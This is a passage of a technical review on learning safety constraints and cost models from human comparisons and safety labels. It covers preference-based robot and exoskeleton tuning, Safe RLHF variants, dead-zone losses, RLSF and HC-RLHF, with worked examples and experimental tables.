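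Both gaits pass with $\lambda = +0.5$. With $\lambda = -0.5$, gait B fails even though the user labeled it safe, and the untried gait passes because it resembles A.

Because the approximate posterior is normal, the rule is the same as a limit on probability:

$$P\big(r(a)>\beta\big) > \Phi(-\lambda).$$

A gait must have at least a 69 per cent chance of being above the threshold when $\lambda$ is −0.5, but only 31 per cent when $\lambda$ is +0.5. Gait B has a 65 per cent chance and the untried gait has a 74 per cent chance.

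The sign of $\lambda$ also determines how far the program can explore. If the answers give no information about a gait, its estimate is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, so with $\beta = 0$ the gait passes for any positive $\lambda$ and fails for any negative one. With a negative $\lambda$, the program can therefore reach new gaits only by moving outwards from gaits that users have judged well. In the example, with $\lambda = -0.5$, an untried gait related only to A needs a prior correlation with A of at least about 0.65 to pass. Under the squared exponential kernel, it must lie within about 0.93 length scales of A.

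### Searching for the best setting

Cosner and colleagues want to find the user's favourite setting, so they choose from the region by Thompson sampling. The program draws a random utility function from the posterior and picks the setting with the highest utility under it. The probability that it picks a given setting is therefore the posterior probability that the setting is the best in the region.

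Suppose setting X has an estimate of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while Y has an estimate of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.9. If the two are independent, Thompson sampling picks X 58 per cent of the time and Y 42 per cent. Y gets many trials because it could turn out to be much better than X. Y passes the rule with $\lambda = -0.5$ even though it has a 19 per cent chance of being below a threshold of 0.

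SA-LineCoSpar adds the region of interest to an earlier method, LineCoSpar. A full posterior over all 13,310 settings would need a covariance matrix with 177 million entries, so each round considers only the settings nearest to a random line through the current favourite, plus those the robot has already tried. There are no answers yet in the first round, so the program picks its settings at random and the region of interest offers no protection.

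Cosner and colleagues first compared the two algorithms in 50 simulated runs. SA-LineCoSpar tried fewer unsafe settings, and its estimate of the best setting was almost as accurate. Lowering $\lambda$ reduced the unsafe trials further and slowed learning only slightly. They plot these results but do not state the counts. The test was favourable because they drew the simulated utilities from the same kind of Gaussian prior that the algorithm assumes.

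### A robot walking between obstacles

The main experiment used a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that had to walk past obstacles to a goal. A simple controller steered it towards the goal. A safety filter then changed each command as little as possible while limiting how quickly the robot could approach an obstacle. The program tuned four settings of this filter. The first, $\alpha$, controls how quickly the robot may approach the edge of the safe area. The others add margins for disturbances ($\varphi$) and for errors in the measured positions of obstacles ($a$ and $b$).

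With $\lambda = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0$, the program ran 30 simulated rounds of three trials each. In these rounds, Cosner and colleagues shifted the measured obstacles by 10 centimetres to imitate errors in perception. Learning continued on the real robot for seven rounds in a laboratory and three outdoors on grass. In total there were 120 trials, 30 of them on the real robot. The next table compares the preferred settings with a cautious setting whose $a$ and $b$ came from worst-case theory.

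| Setting | $\alpha$ | $\varphi$ | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious setting | 2 | 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.485 |
| Preferred after simulation | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Preferred after indoor trials | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Preferred after outdoor trials | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

In simulation, the robot stayed safe with the cautious setting but made no progress towards the goal. With the preferred settings, it got between the obstacles, and Cosner and colleagues report only minor safety violations. The theoretical value of $b$ was nearly ten times 0.05, the largest value in the search grid. The final $\alpha$ of 5 was the highest value in the grid, so the user might have preferred a higher one.

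The experiment shows that the method can work on a real robot, but it is weak evidence that the method works better than others. The trials ended when the user was satisfied, and Cosner and colleagues did not test any other method on the robot. They also reused the answers from simulation on the real robot, which assumes that a setting has the same utility in simulation, in a laboratory and on grass.

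### Learning the whole utility function

Thompson sampling concentrates on the best settings and learns little about the rest. Li and colleagues wanted to understand which gaits exoskeleton users like and dislike, so their algorithm, ROIAL, chooses the gait in the region whose answers should reveal the most about the whole utility function. Let $y$ be the gait's label and $z$ the result of comparing it with the previous gait. The expected information gain is

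$$I(r;z,y) = H(z,y)-\mathbb{E}_r\big[H(z,y\mid r)\big].$$

The entropy $H$ measures in bits how unpredictable the answers are, with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The first term is the model's uncertainty about the answers, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the utilities were known. The program estimates both terms from random samples from the posterior.

For example, suppose we know a gait's utility is exactly at the threshold. Its safety label is unpredictable only because the user is guessing, so both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. Now suppose another gait's utility is equally likely to be 4 or −4, with a noise scale of 1. The label is again unpredictable beforehand, but a user who has tried the gait will almost always label it correctly. The second term falls to 0.13 bits, so the gain is 0.87 bits.

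Under the independence assumption, the gain from both answers is

$$I(r;z,y) = I(r;z)+I(r;y)-I(z;y).$$

The last term removes the overlap between the answers, so the program does not count the same information twice. But the term does not account for overlap from a shared impression of the gait, so the program may overestimate how much information it will get.

In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) tested information gain on comparisons alone. An older method, volume removal, can favour comparing a behaviour with itself, because nobody can predict the answer. Information gain scores such a question zero. In studies with 15 people judging simulated tasks and 12 judging a real robot arm, participants found the information-gain questions easier to answer.

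In another of Bıyık's studies, ten people taught a robot a version of mini-golf. After 15 questions per method, a Gaussian-process model predicted 74 per cent of a person's further choices when the questions were chosen by information gain, and 62 per cent when they were chosen at random. These figures are rough because each person's test had only five questions. But people also rated the shots learned with information gain higher, at 6.9 out of 9 against 5.1. Bıyık co-authored ROIAL, and the thesis gives the best available evidence for ROIAL's way of choosing questions, though not for its use of labels.

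### From simulation to three exoskeleton users

Li and colleagues tested ROIAL on a standard three-input test function and on 50 random functions over a grid of 8,000 points, with five label categories. With lower values of $\lambda$, the program visited the lowest category less often because it needed less evidence to start avoiding a point. With $\lambda = -0.45$, ROIAL predicted comparisons within the region about as well as a version with no restriction, and predicted labels there slightly better. The restriction may have done no harm because using fewer trials on bad points left more for the others.

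The predicted label was usually right or off by one category, and accuracy improved between 80 and 240 trials. ROIAL learned more slowly when the simulated answers were noisier.

The exoskeleton study was much shorter. Three people without disabilities each walked in 40 gaits, 30 for training and 10 for validation, without being told when validation began. Two of them had used the exoskeleton before. The gaits differed in step length, step duration, pelvis roll and pelvis pitch. To save computing time, the program searched only a random 500 of the 1,750 possible gaits before each trial.

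Here $\lambda$ was +0.45, whereas it was negative in the simulations of noisy users. The rule therefore allowed gaits with up to a 67 per cent chance of belonging to the lowest category, which users were told to assign to gaits they would never want to repeat. A positive $\lambda$ suits the aim of mapping the whole utility function but gives the user little protection early on.

In the validation trials, most predicted labels were within one category of the user's label. This is easy to achieve with four categories, since a program that always predicted "neutral" would fail only when the user chose the lowest. To spare users discomfort, the trials also excluded gaits that the model placed in the lowest category, so they can't show how many acceptable gaits the model wrongly rejected.

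All three users disliked gaits with the least pelvis roll or pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. Step duration and pelvis roll most influenced the fitted utilities of the two experienced users, while pelvis pitch most influenced the newcomer's. Because there was only one newcomer, we can't tell whether experience caused the difference. Li and colleagues say that firm conclusions would need larger studies that include people with paralysis, for whom the exoskeleton was designed.

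### Making unsafe trials rarer

Safe exploration algorithms take a stricter approach to the same problem. As Cosner and colleagues describe them, they treat any behaviour below the threshold as catastrophic and guarantee that none is tried. This can be too cautious when an unsafe trial is undesirable rather than catastrophic. The region of interest makes unsafe trials less common but does not rule them out. With $\lambda = -0.5$, a trial can have up to a 31 per cent chance of being unsafe. If all 30 trials on the real robot had been at that limit, the model's expected number of unsafe trials would have been about nine.

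A more negative $\lambda$ lowers the risk but requires much more evidence. Suppose the only evidence about a gait is a series of "safe" labels, with a prior variance and a noise scale of 1. One label gives an estimate of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.90, so the gait needs a second label to pass with $\lambda = -0.5$. Limiting the chance of danger to 1 per cent would require $\lambda = -2.33$ and nine "safe" labels. The program can't collect those labels by running a gait that the rule excludes, so it would have to start from a gait that engineers already knew to be safe.

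Even then, the 1 per cent would be only as reliable as the Laplace approximation and the chosen noise scales.

The four-legged robot could tolerate some unsafe trials because its safety filter stayed on throughout and it was slow, with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second. Cosner and colleagues' argument that the filter is robust assumes that all four settings are positive, but their grid also allowed zero for every setting except $\alpha$, and the preferred combination after the indoor trials had $b = 0$. The same rule would be harder to defend on a fast or heavy robot without a filter.

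### Separate models for preference and feasibility

A program can also choose trials from comparisons and labels without giving them a shared utility. Zhu, Piga and Bemporad (2021), in *C-GLISp*, ask an engineer three questions about each trial: whether the setting is feasible, whether its performance is satisfactory, and whether it is better than the best so far. The answers train three separate functions. The predicted feasibility $\hat G(x)$ of an untried setting $x$ is an average of earlier feasibility labels, coded as 1 or 0, in which labels on nearby settings count for more. The next trial is the setting that minimises

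$$\frac{\hat f(x)}{\Delta\hat F}-\delta_E z(x)+\delta_G\big(1-\hat G(x)\big)+\delta_S\big(1-\hat S(x)\big).$$

Here $\hat f$ is a score fitted to the comparisons, where lower is better, and $\Delta\hat F$ is its range among the settings tried so far. The term $z$ rewards distance from earlier trials, $\hat S$ is the predicted chance of satisfactory performance, and the three $\delta$s are weights. If $\delta_G = 1$, a setting with a predicted feasibility of 0.7 receives a penalty of 0.3, or 30 per cent of the range of scores. A good enough score can outweigh that penalty, so C-GLISp does not forbid risky trials either.

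C-GLISp responds to uncertainty in the opposite way from a region of interest with a negative $\lambda$. When its feasibility function predicts held-out labels poorly, the program reduces $\delta_G$ so that bad predictions don't keep it away from good settings. However, this makes the program take more risks when it is least able to predict which settings are unsafe.

Zhu and colleagues compared C-GLISp with two methods that use only comparisons: its predecessor GLISp and preferential Bayesian optimisation, which uses a Gaussian process. The table gives the results of 100 runs on the hardest of their three test problems.

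| Method | Runs with a feasible final result | Runs within 5% of the true optimum |
|---|---|---|
| C-GLISp | 96 | 0 |
| GLISp | 66 | 28 |
| Preferential Bayesian optimisation | 33 | 0 |

C-GLISp found a feasible setting far more often, but GLISp's feasible results were closer to the optimum. Zhu and colleagues explain that C-GLISp uses more of its trials to look for feasible regions, which leaves fewer for refining the best setting. On the easiest problem, where about a third of the settings were feasible, both methods ended with a feasible result every time. The difference on the hardest problem can't be attributed to the labels alone, because C-GLISp also uses a different exploration term.

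They then used C-GLISp to tune a simulated car that had to keep its lane and overtake another vehicle. After 50 simulated drives and 49 comparisons, C-GLISp found a setting that was feasible and satisfactory. The paper's first author was the only judge, and her first rule for comparisons was that a feasible drive beats an infeasible one. A single utility would therefore have suited her answers too, and fitting both models to those answers could test them directly. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) cites both C-GLISp and the work of Cosner and colleagues.

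## Does good ranking and classification make a reliable safety constraint?

A cost model can rank every pair of behaviours correctly, give each behaviour's cost the correct sign, and still fail to keep an agent safe. Many methods, including Safe RLHF, train a policy (the rule an agent uses to choose actions, or a language model uses to choose words) under a limit on its average cost. That average depends on the size of the costs, but comparisons and safety labels mainly determine their order and signs.

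Suppose a policy makes a robot walk in five ways, each equally often. One cost model gives the walks costs of −1.0, −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and 1.0, which average −0.36. A second model gives the last walk a cost of 6.0 and agrees on the rest, so its average is 0.64. Both models rank the walks the same way and classify only the last one as unsafe. But if the limit on average cost is zero, the policy meets it under the first model and breaks it under the second.

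*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test, under which data are sufficient for a use if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same result in that use. The two cost models imply the same order and the same labels, but the policy meets the limit under one and exceeds it under the other. Order and sign therefore aren't sufficient to determine whether a policy keeps its average cost within a limit.

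Noisy comparisons give some information about the size of the gap between two costs, but they give the least when the gap is large. With a noise scale of 1, estimating the gap between the fourth and fifth walks with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 25 comparisons if the fifth walk's cost is 1.0, and about 2,400 if it is 6.0. Extreme costs are therefore the hardest to estimate, and they can also move an average the most.

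### Which uses need only the order?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model for language models only has to rank responses correctly. In best-of-N sampling, a common use of reward models, a program generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so any transformation of the scores that preserves their order selects the same response.

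They also propose a simpler way to get the order, which is to train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison and use the classifier's log-odds as the score. They compared such classifiers with Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, judging both by best-of-N sampling. Best-of-N sampling is a fair test of how well the scores select responses, but it can't show whether they would work in a constraint. A response scores zero when the classifier predicts it would win half its comparisons, so even if every response in the data were dangerous, about half would score above zero.

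| Use of the fitted function | What it must get right |
|---|---|
| Keep the best of several responses | Order |
| Reject each unsafe response | Sign |
| Limit the share of unsafe responses | Sign |
| Limit the average cost | Size |
| Subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward | Size |

Sun and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry model is correct and comparisons are plentiful, a neural network's scores approach the true rewards, apart from an added constant. But their bound on the error in the gap between two rewards has $p(1-p)$ in the denominator, where $p$ is close to the probability of the more likely comparison result, so the bound grows as the gap widens. An error of 0.001 in $p$ shifts the estimated gap by about 0.006 when the gap is 1.4, and by about 0.6 when it is 6.4. They therefore advise comparing items that are close in reward.

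A developer can also choose a constraint that depends only on the sign of each response's cost. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) replaces the cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$ and requires the new average to be zero, so very safe responses can no longer offset unsafe ones. Near the end of training, only a few responses in each batch were still unsafe, compared with about a third under Safe RLHF's limit on the average cost. The size of a positive cost still affects training, because larger costs add more to the penalty.

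### Heavy tails and the dead zone

Accidents often lead to more accidents. A robot that has hit one obstacle may still be surrounded by others, so a few runs can have far more collisions than the rest, giving the distribution a heavy tail. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, by Li, Ruan and Geng, argues that Bradley–Terry fits miss this tail. In one of their tasks, the fitted costs were roughly symmetric and their average was too low, so a policy could meet the learned limit while breaking the true one.

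The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't require costs to be distributed symmetrically, because its logistic curve describes errors in people's answers, not the spread of costs across runs. A likelier explanation is that answers have less influence once a cost is large. An "unsafe" label pushes a cost up by 0.27 when the cost is 1, but by only 0.02 when the cost is 4. These amounts are the same whether the run had 50 collisions or 500.

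Li, Ruan and Geng's remedy is a dead zone, a band of costs from zero to $\delta$. The loss for a "safe" label stays at $-\log\sigma(-C)$, but the loss for an "unsafe" label becomes

$$-\log\sigma(C-\delta).$$

An unsafe run's cost must now be $\delta$ higher to give the same loss as before. With $\delta = 1$, the upward push at a cost of 1 rises from 0.27 to 0.5.

The two expressions inside the logarithms look like the probabilities of the two labels, but they no longer add up to one. The missing part is

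$$1-\sigma(-C)-\sigma(C-\delta) = \sigma(C)-\sigma(C-\delta).$$

This is the probability that the ordinal formula gives to a middle category with thresholds at 0 and $\delta$. The dead-zone loss is therefore the likelihood of a three-category model fitted to data that contains no middle answers.

The dead zone changes what a cost of 0 means when labels are noisy. Suppose people call a run unsafe half the time. From its labels alone, an ordinary fit gives the run a cost of 0, but a fit with a dead zone gives it $\delta/2$. With $\delta = 1$, a run gets a cost of 0 if people call it unsafe about 41 per cent of the time, so the dead zone partly acts as a stricter threshold.

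Li, Ruan and Geng prove that if training starts from the same costs and uses the same step size, every unsafe run has a higher cost with the dead zone than without it. They conclude that the fitted distribution has a heavier right tail. The proof considers only the label term and assumes each run's cost can change independently, whereas a real network also fits comparisons and shares its weights across runs. More importantly, adding the same constant to every unsafe cost would also satisfy the conclusion, so the proof doesn't show that the dead zone recovers the true shape of the tail.

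In the five-walk example, adding $\delta$ to the one unsafe cost raises the average by $\delta/5$. The first cost model's average would rise above zero once $\delta$ exceeded 1.8. Whether that made the model more accurate would depend on the true cost, which can't be determined from the order or the labels.

### What the experiments found

The main tests used Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In three of them, a robot had to reach a goal, push a box or press the right button, and the true cost was the number of collisions. The next table shows the trained policies' average true cost over five random seeds, with the return, a measure of task performance, in brackets. The plain fit uses the Safe RLHF loss without a dead zone. The last column is for an agent trained with the true cost.

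| Task (limit) | Dead zone | Plain fit | True cost known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 18.50 (23.41) | 26.97 (24.26) | 20.70 (23.50) |
| Push (35) | 34.86 (3.20) | 41.85 (4.09) | 36.17 (4.77) |
| Button (40) | 37.51 (8.73) | 50.78 (9.01) | 38.25 (8.96) |

The policies trained with the plain fit violated all three limits, while those trained with the dead zone met them. The dead zone reduced the return slightly on Goal and Button, but by 22 per cent on Push.

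The Button results show most clearly that accuracy isn't enough for a reliable safety constraint. The plain fit had an accuracy of 82 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the dead-zone fit, but the plain fit's policy exceeded the limit by more than a quarter. The plain fit still scored that policy as acceptable, with an average learned cost of −0.51.

The differences were smaller on three running and walking tasks, each with a cost limit of 5. The dead-zone fit met the limit on all three, with costs of 4.66, 4.62 and 4.85. The plain fit's costs were 5.58, 4.91 and 5.89, so it met the limit only on the second task, a simulated two-legged walker, where it also earned a higher return than the dead-zone fit.

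These results don't isolate the dead zone, because the full method differs from the plain fit in two other ways. It adds a term to the loss that rewards variance among the fitted costs, and it learns from 18,000 stored answers before policy training and 2,000 new ones during it. The plain fit had the same budget of 20,000 but collected its answers during policy training. A cleaner test keeps the rest of the method and changes only the starting value of $\delta$:

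| $\delta$ | Goal: cost (return) | Push: cost (return) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.05 (24.55) | 42.50 (4.15) |
| 0.1 | 27.46 (24.79) | 40.26 (3.81) |
| 1 | 18.50 (23.41) | 34.86 (3.20) |
| 2 | 16.49 (22.51) | 30.91 (2.96) |

Larger dead zones led to lower costs, so the dead zone does account for most of the gain in safety. But the table also shows that the results depend heavily on choosing $\delta$ well. Li, Ruan and Geng object to tightening the limit by hand because developers wouldn't know the true limit in practice. Choosing the starting $\delta$ poses the same difficulty, although their method adjusts $\delta$ later.

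The 2,000 new answers also mattered. Without them, the policy's cost was 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push, above both limits even with the dead zone. One possible reason is that training pushes the policy towards behaviour whose cost the model underestimates, and only new labels can correct those estimates.

To test their explanation, Li, Ruan and Geng measured the distance between the fitted and true cost distributions. On Goal, it was 16.8 with the dead zone and 42.7 with the plain fit, which supports the argument about tails. On a driving task with a blocked road, the distances were nearly equal, at 5.9 and 6.0, but they report that the plain fit still exceeded the limit. The overall shape of the distribution is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

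All the robot and driving experiments used simulated judges that answered from the true cost without error. These answers reveal only the order and sign of the costs, so the sizes of the fitted costs probably came from the assumption that a run's cost is the sum of its steps' costs, the extra terms in the loss, and the point at which training stopped. Li, Ruan and Geng acknowledge that the method assumes noiseless and consistent feedback.

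A small test with wrong answers measured only the distance between cost distributions, not whether the policies stayed within their limits. On Goal, 10 per cent noise raised the dead-zone fit's distance from 16.8 to 36.8, still below the plain fit's 60.1. At 30 per cent noise, the dead-zone fit did slightly worse than the plain fit, at 82.8 against 79.6.

A preliminary test on language models used human answers from the Safe RLHF dataset to train Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, as the judge, the full method had win rates of 82.1 per cent for harmlessness and 80.7 per cent for helpfulness, compared with 76.5 and 79.4 per cent for Safe RLHF. The average learned costs were almost equal, at −3.03 and −2.97. Both were well below zero, so the test suggests that the full method may improve responses but doesn't show whether the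 dead zone makes a limit more reliable.

### Counting unsafe steps

Another way to handle the size of the cost is to give it a unit. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) assign every step of a run a cost of 0 or 1, so the total (before any discounting of later steps) is the number of unsafe steps. Li, Ruan and Geng used this method, RLSF, as their other main baseline. They describe it as a Bradley–Terry method, but it uses only safety labels and no comparisons.

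A person watches a run, divided into segments, and labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. If $p_t$ is the estimated probability that step $t$ is safe, the probability that the whole segment is safe is the product of the $p_t$. Over a long segment this product collapses towards zero, which makes training unstable. RLSF instead gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. The best fit for a given kind of step is

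$$p = \frac{g}{g+b},$$

where $g$ and $b$ are how often it appears in safe and unsafe segments. The step has a cost of 1 if $p$ is below one half.

With correct labels, a truly unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so RLSF always counts it as unsafe. But RLSF also counts some harmless steps as unsafe. If a robot crosses a clear patch of floor in 40 safe segments and in 60 segments where it later hits something, $p$ is 0.4 and crossing that patch gets a cost of 1. Chirra and colleagues prove that the learned cost is therefore never lower than the true cost, so a policy that meets the limit under the learned cost also meets it under the true one. The guarantee requires correct labels, data on every kind of step and a known limit.

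That caution reduced return in Li, Ruan and Geng's experiments. On Goal, RLSF's policy had a true cost of 8.20, below the limit of 20, but a learned cost of 89.52, and its return was only 5.78. They attribute this to long segments, which mix more harmless steps with unsafe ones. Chirra and colleagues report near-optimal performance for RLSF in their own experiments, so its poor result here may be due more to segment length than to counting unsafe steps.

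### A guarantee about the learned average

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains a language model under a deliberately strict limit on cost. It then generates responses to prompts set aside for testing, scores them with the cost model and calculates an upper bound on the average cost:

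$$U = \bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}.$$

Here $\bar C$ is the average of the $m$ scores, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ comes from Student's $t$-distribution and depends on the chosen risk of error. The program returns the language model only if $U$ is at or below the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and a 10 per cent risk, $U$ is about 0.2 above the average, so if the limit is zero, a model with an average score of −0.3 passes and one with −0.1 fails.

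In HC-RLHF, Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model on harmlessness comparisons alone. They leave out Safe RLHF's label terms, which they describe as artificially inflating the costs of harmful responses and deflating those of harmless ones. But those terms tie zero to people's judgments of safety, and HC-RLHF keeps Safe RLHF's limit of zero without giving a separate reason for it. Adding the same amount to every cost leaves the comparisons unchanged, so responses with an average cost of −3 could just as well have an average of 2 and fail the test.

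The guarantee covers the average learned cost on prompts like those in the test. It assumes independent test prompts, a normally distributed sample mean, and the same mix of prompts after release. It doesn't cover errors in the cost model or the share of harmful responses. If four-fifths of a language model's responses have a cost of −5 and the rest have a cost of 10, the average is −2. The language model would easily pass a test with 4,000 prompts, although the cost model scores a fifth of the responses as harmful.

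In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the failure rate were 10 per cent, the chance of no failures in 30 independent trials would be about 4 per cent. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show how well the test detects unsafe models. The trials also used the learned cost to define failure.

In another experiment, Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF each trained a 3-billion-parameter model at cost limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. There was only one run per limit, but the results suggest that zero was an easy target on this scale. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the responses separately from the cost model, found HC-RLHF's less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29, with 25 ties. This is some evidence of a real improvement, but it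 doesn't show that either model met a meaningful limit.

According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a later method called RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of only its average. Some constraints of this kind depend only on the order of the costs. For example, a developer could require that the new model be no more likely than a trusted older model to exceed any given cost level. Shifting or stretching the cost scale would change both models' scores in the same way, so it wouldn't affect whether the new model meets the requirement.

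### Checks on a fitted cost model

Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs is the easiest check. Developers should report it separately for pairs of safe items, pairs of unsafe items and mixed pairs. A model can have high overall accuracy because mixed pairs are easy, yet rank unsafe items little better than chance. The sizes of the unsafe items' scores matter most when the constraint limits the average score. Even perfect ranking accuracy doesn't show whether the model's zero is in the right place.

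Developers should also report classification accuracy near the threshold separately. Suppose a model classifies 98 per cent of 900 clear cases correctly and 60 per cent of 100 borderline ones. Its overall accuracy is 94 per cent, which hides its poor accuracy on the cases where the threshold matters. Developers can find borderline items by looking for costs near zero, but they should also include items on which annotators disagree, since a model can misclassify an item and still give it a cost far from zero. They should count unsafe items that pass separately from safe items that fail, because the two errors have different consequences.

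Calibration tests whether the predicted probabilities match the labels. Among 200 held-out items with a predicted probability of being safe near 85 per cent, people should call about 170 safe. If they call only 140 safe, the gap is about six standard errors and the model is overconfident. A simple correction fits

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(-(aC+b)\big)$$

to some of the held-out labels, with the rest kept for testing. The number $b$ moves the zero and $a$ changes the scale. This correction is especially useful after training with a dead zone, because $\sigma(-C)$ is then no longer the fitted chance of a "safe" label.

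These checks use stored data, and a new policy's outputs may differ from it. Developers should sample those outputs at random, have people label them, and compare the share labelled unsafe with the share the cost model predicts. If the model predicts 5 per cent and people find 12 unsafe outputs in 100, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a true rate of 5 per cent would give 12 or more in fewer than 1 per cent of such samples. If people find none in 300, the true rate is probably below about 1 per cent.

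Li, Ruan and Geng use the same comparison to adjust $\delta$ during training. Their formula updates $\delta$ by gradient descent on the squared difference between the two rates. But the predicted rate is computed by counting costs above zero, so the formula as written gives no useful gradient with respect to $\delta$. Anyone reusing the method would need another rule for adjusting $\delta$, such as raising it when the model predicts too few violations.

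A cost model can predict the correct rate of unsafe outputs and still misclassify individual outputs. If it passes ten unsafe outputs and rejects ten safe ones, the predicted rate is exactly right. A correct rate also doesn't show that the average cost is right, since both cost models in the five-walk example predict that 20 per cent of walks are unsafe, yet their average costs differ. If the limit is on average harm, someone has to measure harm directly on a sample, for instance by counting collisions.

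That sample has to be large when the distribution is heavy-tailed. Suppose 99 per cent of runs have 10 collisions and 1 per cent have 500, so the true average is 14.9. A random sample of 50 runs has a 61 per cent chance of containing none of the bad ones. Its average would then be 10, which would pass a limit of 12. With 300 runs, the chance of missing every bad run falls to about 5 per cent.
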